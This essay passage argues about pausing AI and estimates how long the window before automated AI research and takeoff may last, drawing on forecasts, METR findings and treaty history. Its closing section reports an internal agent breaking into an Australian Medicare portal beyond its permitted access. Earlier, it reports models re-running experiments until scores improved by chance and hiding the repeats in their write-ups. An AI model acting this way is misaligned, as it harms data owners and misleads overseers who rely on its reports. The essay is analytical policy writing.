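Barnett also argues that a very long pause would need a powerful global regime, probably a world government, because any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich. Governments can't even stop one another from running tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. AI development would also get easier to hide as it got cheaper. Barnett estimated that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ calculations to train, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so if that continued, a ban that raised chip prices by 1,000% would lose its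 effect in about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would cut the cost further. To stop small groups from developing them, the regime might have to monitor scientists everywhere and restrict what they could publish.

In the launch example, suppose there is a chance *r* that the pause never ends and the government never gets to choose. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which beats launching now if *r* is below about 29%. But if the pause also left the world under a permanent tyranny as bad as a failed launch, *r* would have to be below about 12%. The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* opposes a pause partly because the enforcement it would need could raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

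Barnett's 10% to 50% chance of long-lasting legal limits on AI is not an estimate of *r*, because he includes restrictions that eventually end and doesn't assume that anyone starts with a short pause. He accepts that a global police state could be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for an imminent catastrophe was too weak.

Advocates of a pause reply that early action would make extreme surveillance unnecessary. When asked about putting spyware on every computer, the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advises acting soon. It also supports banning some research, since further breakthroughs might make superintelligence so easy to build that no one could stop it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests designing AI chips and data centres so that regulators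 can quickly shut them off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also includes a research ban, but its drafters hope to keep the ban fairly narrow, with hardly any effect outside AI.

This is a good reply for a pause of a few years, while the most advanced models still need big, visible data centres. It is weaker for a pause of several decades, and the research ban is the part most likely to grow into the kind of control Barnett fears. Advocates accept the need for enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for it.

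Holly Elmore, who left a job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause, imagines a treaty overseen by a body such as the United Nations. In *Pause World*, she writes that democratic countries would have a say through that body, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would represent more of the world's people than a race between companies does. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a series of short posts, she is baffled that people who had been resigning themselves to death from AI a year earlier now fear that AGI would never get built.

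Some of Barnett's critics add that governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted a world police state. If so, the pause would probably collapse and people would lose much less than their freedom. This is a strong objection, because the harder a global regime is to build, the less likely a permanent pause becomes. But governments could still tighten their controls a little each year without ever voting for a police state, and a few powerful ones might be enough to impose the rules on everyone else. A treaty with an expiry date would reduce this risk, because supporters would have to win the argument again to extend the pause.

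### Other dangers during a delay

Slower progress could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. *State risk* is danger that accumulates with time spent in a given situation. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the danger in each year depends on the world's level of technology. For example, a world with nuclear weapons but poor defences against engineered viruses would be in danger for as long as it stayed that way.

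The model calculates total state risk by multiplying the yearly danger at each level of technology by the years spent there, then adding the results. If the total is *X*, the chance of survival is e^(−*X*). Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous period with a hazard of 1% a year. The *hazard* is the chance that a harm happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the period lasts 50 years, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61%. If faster progress cuts it to 25 years, the chance rises to about 78%. Stopping progress partway through would be worst, because humanity would stay in the dangerous period, and after 500 years at the same hazard its chance of survival would be below 1%.

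Growth could also lower the danger. As people get richer, they have more to lose and an extra purchase matters less to them, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Danger might rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer years sooner. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier, solo-authored version that even a short period of stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future.

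Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about state risk covers only a slowdown in all technology at once, and they write that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Some readers nevertheless take their model as an argument against a pause on AI. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, for instance, claims that it dismantles much of the case for pausing technology, which is more than the model shows.

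A pause on AI alone could let safety research and defences against pandemics catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which risky technology speeds up while protective measures improve at their own pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Advocates of a pause want a selective slowdown, limited to AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aims to avoid one path that ends in extinction and does not oppose technology in general. The case for a selective slowdown is weaker if AI would have produced the vaccines and other defences.

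The danger from superintelligence may also be mainly a *step risk*, which comes from each move to a more capable model, regardless of speed. If each step is like a round of Russian roulette, going slower doesn't help, but stopping before a fatal step does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider cases in which speed changes the danger of each step. They make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 2 and safety policy stays the same, halving the speed halves the total risk from a given series of steps. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, and if it is below 1, going faster is safer. Supporters of pacing in effect assume that ζ is above 1 for AI because developers in a hurry skip tests, but the model can't establish whether it is.

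Critics have also questioned the claim that wealth leads to safety. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, objects that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Another, in the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, points out that if danger is low today and would be very high at its peak, halting growth could be better than continuing towards that peak. This holds only if today's danger is very low or the halt is temporary.

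In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more wealth and less risk. But if AI pushed growth above that rate, slowing down would make people safer, so the result is compatible with pacing AI.

The length of the pause matters a great deal. Suppose other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year and advanced AI would end them at once. A two-year pause would then add about 0.2 percentage points of risk, which even modest progress on AI safety could outweigh. A 200-year pause would add about 18 points, more than half the 30% risk it was meant to avoid, and the search for safer AI could still fail.

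## Estimating how long the window is

A forecaster can estimate the length of the window by splitting it into three periods and estimating each one. *Time to automation* runs from today until AI can do AI research without humans. *Takeoff* runs from then until AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. *Settling time* runs from the end of takeoff until an outcome is locked in.

### Adding up the three stretches

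The numbers in this example are illustrative and in years.

| Stretch | Low | Middle | High | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to automation | 1 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Takeoff | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Settling time | 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 29.5 |
| Whole window | 2 | 9.5 | 53 | 51 |

Settling time accounts for 29.5 of the 51 years between the low and high totals (58%), but forecasters have mostly studied the other two stretches. If settling never took more than 10 years, the gap would shrink to 31 years, and time to automation would account for the largest share of it.

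Three low values are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. If each stretch had an independent 10% chance of being as short as its low value, the chance of all three being that short would be one in a thousand. But the stretches are probably linked, since whatever made AI good at research early would tend to shorten takeoff too. Very short and very long windows are therefore more likely than they would be if the stretches were independent.

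The stretches can also overlap. An AI system might seize control halfway through takeoff, in which case the window would close before settling time began.

### When AI could take over AI research

AI research takes software engineering and what researchers call taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a review for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find good evidence that AI is improving rapidly at engineering, but the evidence on taste is less clear.

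The best-known measure of engineering skill comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models in March 2025, it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

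At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. By November 2026, growth had not slowed on METR's measure.

Suppose AI could do a research company's engineering once its horizon reached a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take 22 months and end in late 2028. At 7 months each, the slower rate that Fist and colleagues cite from METR's January figures, it would take until mid-2030. Tripling the 2,000-hour threshold would add only about six months at the faster rate.

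Most of Fist and colleagues' evidence on taste comes from Anthropic's own findings. Over eight months, the company's models quickly became good at open-ended tasks from its technical staff that require thinking up several approaches and choosing among them. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, models and two human researchers each had roughly five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. The project included only two researchers, so it can't show how the models would compare with experts in general.

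Anthropic has also published a graph of how its research and development tasks have shifted between levels of automation. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would lead the research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

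If AI did 25% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Real work doesn't divide so neatly, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead. Still, a company could automate most of its research and see only a modest change in pace until AI was doing nearly all of it.

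METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz reports the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the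 two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten, which would mean each researcher in effect doing ten days' work in a day.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which seems consistent with the finding that progress doubled. But in a May review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The finding that progress doubled is stronger than the survey, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

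OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. It measured how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that the error score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. However, all the text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the models may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text.

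Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised their forecast within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in research taste, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's automation figures, and mid-2028 by extending the speed-up that staff report. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

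OpenAI is aiming to have an automated AI researcher slightly later, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September and is making strong progress towards the full researcher. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose what to study and judge the results.

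### Reasons to expect automation later

Research also means coming up with something new, and models have done badly at that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing time on AI chips and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much the technique slowed training.

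Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups. A company using such models would need people to check every result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were newer, and their training data probably included the human method, but they did not fully solve the task either. Models therefore still had trouble carrying out a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one.

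Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their experiment covers a single invention, so it can't show how often models would succeed on others. The result is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI could double the pace of research by doing most of the engineering while the company still depended on its researchers for nearly all the original ideas.

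METR itself found weaknesses in models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did better in Anthropic's AI safety project, perhaps because it gave them a measure of performance to improve. It is harder to define what makes a test for AI useful, and harder to train a model to produce a useful one.

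AI agents perform just as unevenly on day-to-day work at OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November. The company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Such gaps could close within months, but if even a few stayed open, a company would still need its human researchers.

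### How long takeoff could last

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 18 months as the length of a takeoff at full speed, but only "for the sake of example". The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The 18 months also start when AI fully automates coding, which could happen well before AI automates the rest of AI research. The same takeoff would be shorter if measured from that later point.

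The length of the window depends on the strength of the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The loop would be weaker if each round needed more work than the last because the easy discoveries had already been made, or if researchers had to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

Suppose AI has to double its abilities ten times during takeoff and the first doubling takes four months. Takeoff lasts about 18 months if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, 40 months if every doubling takes the same time, and almost nine years if each takes 20% longer. A fairly small difference in the strength of the loop can therefore change the length of takeoff from months to most of a decade. Nobody has yet measured that strength for fully automated research.

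METR's findings at Anthropic give some indirect evidence about how long the window is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes them as strong evidence that automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Recent improvements in AI added more research labour than Davidson had expected. They also doubled progress before any shortage of computing power stopped them, which is evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage to limit progress immediately. But a shortage could still limit progress later, and some algorithms may only be discoverable by training ever larger models. Davidson still considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up until it reaches superintelligence, "far from inevitable".

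Fist and colleagues go further and allow that fully automated research might only sustain the present trend. In the 40-month case, AI labour only offsets the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. They also mention that AI could run short of data, or that progress in mathematics and programming might not transfer to messier work.

Writing in August 2026, they could point out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. METR has since found the doubling at Anthropic on the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, which rates models on a single scale. The results for public models alone could still be read as one jump in an otherwise steady trend, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, but METR's data also cover unreleased models. METR's finding makes it harder to argue that AI's contribution to research has had no visible effect, but it doesn't show what will happen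 once AI does all the research.

Cotra finds that if the present acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Forecasts like these combine the time until research is automated with the length of the takeoff that follows, so a single date doesn't show how long each would last. Suppose a more cautious forecaster gives 2047. They might expect automated research in 2030 and then a very long takeoff, or automated research in 2045 and then a quick one. The difference matters for anyone planning a pause, because the first scenario leaves many years to study powerful AI systems and the second leaves hardly any.

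### How long an outcome takes to settle

A model can perform very well in the laboratory and still change little outside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around electricity and learned new ways to organise the work.

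Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Adoption is especially slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people, partly for safety reasons. It also depends on regulators, trade unions and hospital boards, which do not work faster when models do.

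A new drug, for example, typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wants regulators to prepare for a surge in AI-designed drugs so that they don't hold up treatments that work. Amodei also warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". So slow institutions might delay a bad outcome, but they would also delay the laws meant to prevent it.

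How much slow adoption lengthens the window depends on which outcome we're considering. People could lose control gradually only if companies and governments handed over millions of decisions to AI, and that could well take decades. A dictator who wanted a loyal machine army would have to buy it, test it and replace the soldiers, which would probably take years. But an AI takeover could begin inside the company that built the system, before anyone else had adopted it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into outside companies that had not given them access.

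With the middle values from the example, automation and takeoff together last 4.5 years. That is the whole window if the danger is a takeover that needs no settling time, but a gradual loss of control that takes another 30 years would extend it to 34.5 years. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI research could therefore disagree about the window by decades because they are worried about different dangers.

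The argument for slow adoption also has a weak point. People had to install past technologies and reorganise work around them. AI that outperformed top experts might do much of that itself, for instance by redesigning a factory in an afternoon and then managing it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such AI would still need permission, money and a record of safe use. This seems right for a hospital under ordinary laws, but less so for an army at war or a company that owns its data centres.

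### How estimates go wrong

One common mistake is to compare dates for different milestones. The forecasts below all appeared in 2026.

| What AI would be able to do | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April |
| Replace a company's human researchers | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November |
| Do over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 | A METR model cited by Fist and colleagues, August |
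| Do nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, November |
| Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November |

The table has AI replacing researchers before the programmers who work for them, which makes no sense as a sequence, because the two forecasts were made seven months apart. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives mid-2028 for programmers, while Daniel Kokotajlo's previous estimate was late 2029. That forecast should have a wide margin of error, since it moved by more than a year in three months.

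The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up research by about 1.7 times, a speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

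Trends on benchmarks may also fail to carry over to real research. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on the same kind of tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have accelerated as much. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average on a set of Epoch staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

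Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by converting models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and comparing them with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For example, a model with a benchmark-based horizon of eight hours would have a real horizon of about 15 minutes at OpenAI.

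Some of this gap may come from the conversion. The conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models in September, whereas METR's own tests in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. Some of the tasks at OpenAI and Google may also have been impossible for anyone. Anthropic, which has released less data, may be ahead of both companies. But a gap several times smaller would still be large.

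A constant gap would delay automation less than its size suggests. If the real horizon were always 33 times shorter than the benchmark one, it would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's rate. A growing gap, which Naam believes is what we have, would be more serious. The real horizon would then grow more slowly than the benchmark one, and adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark forecast would not correct it.

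The scale itself is also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI has even steps, as the degrees on a thermometer do, so a chart can hide a slowdown or show one that didn't happen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of AI's early growth on this measure was therefore easy to achieve. The growth since March 2025 started from about an hour, above that easy stretch, so Fithian's finding gives less reason to discount it.

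Better statistics can't settle which time horizon would amount to fully automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that this is unclear, as is whether any finite horizon would be enough. A company's software is never finished, and its engineers remember why they made choices years ago. The group therefore now prefers to forecast from how much AI speeds up engineers, though that measure depends heavily on engineers' own reports.

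Finally, people may not realise the window is closing until it has closed. The pace of Anthropic's progress doubled from October 2025, but METR's report reached the public only in November 2026, with most of the best evidence removed. If the window were two years long, half of it would have passed before outsiders learned that the pace had changed. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so public tests can show what AI could do some months ago.

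The average length of the window is a poor guide for planning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the window lasts 2 years, a 40% chance that it lasts 9.5 years and a 30% chance that it lasts 53 years. The average is about 20 years, but a government that planned to have its safeguards ready in 20 years would have a 70% chance of being too late.

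## Judging what can be done in a short window

A window of two or three years might be long enough for some preparations and far too short for others. Ten teams can test ten safety methods at once, and extra computing power lets each team run more experiments. But inspectors can't enforce a law until parliament passes it, and observing a system for a year takes a full year. How much can be done in the window therefore depends heavily on how much of the work has to happen in order.

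### Steps that have to happen in order

Suppose a country wants to put inspectors inside its AI companies. Researchers need 24 months to work out how to inspect a model. Parliament then takes 18 months to pass a law, a new agency takes 12 months to hire and train inspectors, and the inspectors need 12 months of practice before anyone can rely on their findings. The plan takes 66 months. If extra researchers cut the first step to 6 months, it takes 48. Even if AI did the research instantly, the plan would take 42 months, which is too long for a three-year window.

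The country could save more time by starting some steps early. Parliament could debate the law while the researchers worked, and the agency could train inspectors during the last 12 months of the debate. With the research done in 6 months, the plan would take 18 + 12 = 30 months. But the country might train inspectors for a law that never passes.

Some of the steps needed to slow AI development have to happen in order. As Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies that wanted to pace AI would first have to agree on what counts as paced development, such as a limit on what models can do or on how much computing power goes into new ones. Then they would have to agree on how to check compliance, and the government would have to make the agreement binding. Money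 could speed up research on methods of checking, which Singer describes as a very young science, but nobody could check compliance until the companies had agreed on a standard.

More computing power can shorten some kinds of observation. If a fault appears about once in 1,000 days of use, testers can run 1,000 copies of a model and expect to see the fault within a day. But if it appears only after a model has worked in the same company for a year, perhaps because staff have stopped checking its work by then, running more copies won't reveal it any sooner. Trust between rivals also takes time. If a foreign country sends inspectors every three months, it can check for good behaviour only eight times in two years, however many inspectors it sends.

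### How long comparable work took

Two treaties, a vaccine and a law give a rough idea of how fast institutions can move.

| Work | Start | Agreement or approval | In effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961: UN resolution asks for a treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | June 1974: first paper linking CFC gases to ozone loss | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
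| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine | January 2020: scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | December 2020, in the UK | December 2020 | 11 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021: European Commission proposes the law | May 2024 | August 2026: powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |

Only the vaccine would have fitted into a two-year window. But the totals depend on when the count starts. Governments began formal talks on the Montreal Protocol in December 1986 and signed it nine months later. Most of the 14 years were spent establishing that there was a problem and persuading governments to act.

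The EU started earlier relative to its problem, but AI still changed before the law was finished. The Commission's proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add such rules to a bill they were already negotiating. Companies have had to follow them since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

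A treaty can also take decades to work properly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they checked the sites it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model for inspections in 1997. Nobody can be sure that inspectors of AI development would find the gaps in their methods more quickly.

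### What made the fast cases fast

The vaccine took 11 months, after decades of research on messenger RNA, the molecule it uses, and years of work on related coronaviruses. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials and started manufacturing before they had the results, much as the imaginary country trained inspectors before it had a law.

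Success was also easy to measure. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants. Of the 170 who fell ill with COVID-19 in the main count, 162 had received a placebo and only 8 the vaccine. Spending more money on a bigger trial would have produced 170 cases sooner, but it could not have shortened the three-week wait between doses or the follow-up of about two months that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted after the second dose.

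The last stage of the ozone talks was quick for other reasons. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986. Substitutes were in development. Scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave governments a measurable sign of danger. Governments also started with a modest deal, which only halved production of the main CFCs, and tightened it from 1990 onwards.

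AI shares some of these advantages. Few companies can train the most advanced models, and governments could start with a weak rule and strengthen it later. They could also build on existing measures, including laws in California, New York and Illinois that Amodei supported because they make AI developers more open about their safety practices.

But refrigerator makers had a substitute for CFCs, while a company that gives up a more capable model has none. Researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model, unlike the ozone layer, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The vaccine makers wanted to finish quickly and stood to profit from doing so, whereas rules that slow AI companies down would cost them money, so many would have good reason to drag out the negotiations. On balance, AI looks more like the long early years of the ozone problem than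 the nine months at the end.

### Decades of change in a few years

Institutions may also have much more to deal with than in the past. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans, because companies keep buying more computing power and using it more efficiently.

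This growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny part of the world's research. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people, the human total stays the same, and AI's total grows tenfold a year. The combined total rises by about 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third. Institutions could get used to slow change and then have about a year to adjust to a much faster pace.

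To illustrate that pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with a 24-hour deadline they would have made a different and much riskier decision.

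Faster technological change would be harder to manage because people would still think and talk at the same speed, and many institutions would keep their schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. They also give the example of the FDA, which during the pandemic held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

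They assume that a shortage of researchers is the main thing holding technology back. They accept that this is less true in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Slow adoption could also give institutions more time, but not against an engineered virus, which could do enormous harm even if only one group used it.

### What can wait for better AI

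Some people who expect superintelligence think that preventing misalignment is the only preparation that matters, so everyone should work on it and leave the rest until later. They argue that humanity would lose control to a misaligned superintelligence, making other plans useless, while one that does what people want could solve the remaining problems better than they could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, paying people to search by hand today has limited value. They also see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology, because it will probably arrive late. They would still like a few people to become experts in it.

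They give several reasons why other work can't wait. The first danger might come from a group of people who already hold some power and use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. This is easier than an AI system seizing control without willing human help. Superintelligence developed afterwards couldn't restore democracy, because it would belong to the new rulers.

Some work takes years, such as negotiating treaties and teaching officials enough about AI to make good decisions about it. The people in charge during takeoff will mostly be those already in charge when it starts, since political terms usually last years and companies can take months to replace a chief executive.

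Certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rival countries each want to develop superintelligence first, and one of them has a 20% chance. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. If the value of resources is the square root of a country's share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. The stronger country would also prefer a guaranteed 80%, worth about 0.89, to its 80% chance of everything, worth 0.8. Once it had won, though, keeping everything would be worth 1, so it would have no reason to share. The two countries would have to make a binding deal in advance, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to do that.

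Early rules can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new space agreements by around 2027, and countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons.

People can also prepare to use better AI as soon as it arrives. Officials in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the strongest models available to the public. If AI became an excellent adviser six months before a critical decision, but a ministry needed a year to approve it, the minister would have to decide without it. Developers could also work out in advance how AI should behave in a crisis, such as when a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional.

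Sorting tasks this way is hard without knowing the order in which AI will acquire its abilities. More of the work can wait if AI becomes good at drafting and checking treaties before it becomes dangerous, and much less can if the dangerous abilities come first. A government that can't tell which will happen should start the slow steps now and postpone the research that AI would speed up most. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, for much of this preparation, little would be lost if it turned out to be unnecessary.

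They also suggest that starting the intelligence explosion *earlier* might help. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for AI to make later, so the change could happen over more years, with useful AI advisers available for more of them. But this would shorten the time before automation in order to lengthen takeoff. If automation came a year earlier and takeoff lasted only six months longer, people would lose six months overall.

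### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. Early on 19 June it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files.

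OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

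| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| Internal record to the email | At least 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

The government was responsible for only about a tenth of the delay. If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of recording it, the total would have fallen from 92 days to about 66. Most of those 66 days would have been spent finding the breach. Better automatic monitoring could shorten that stage, and extra computing power would help. Over the same 92 days, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by about 80% at METR's latest rate.

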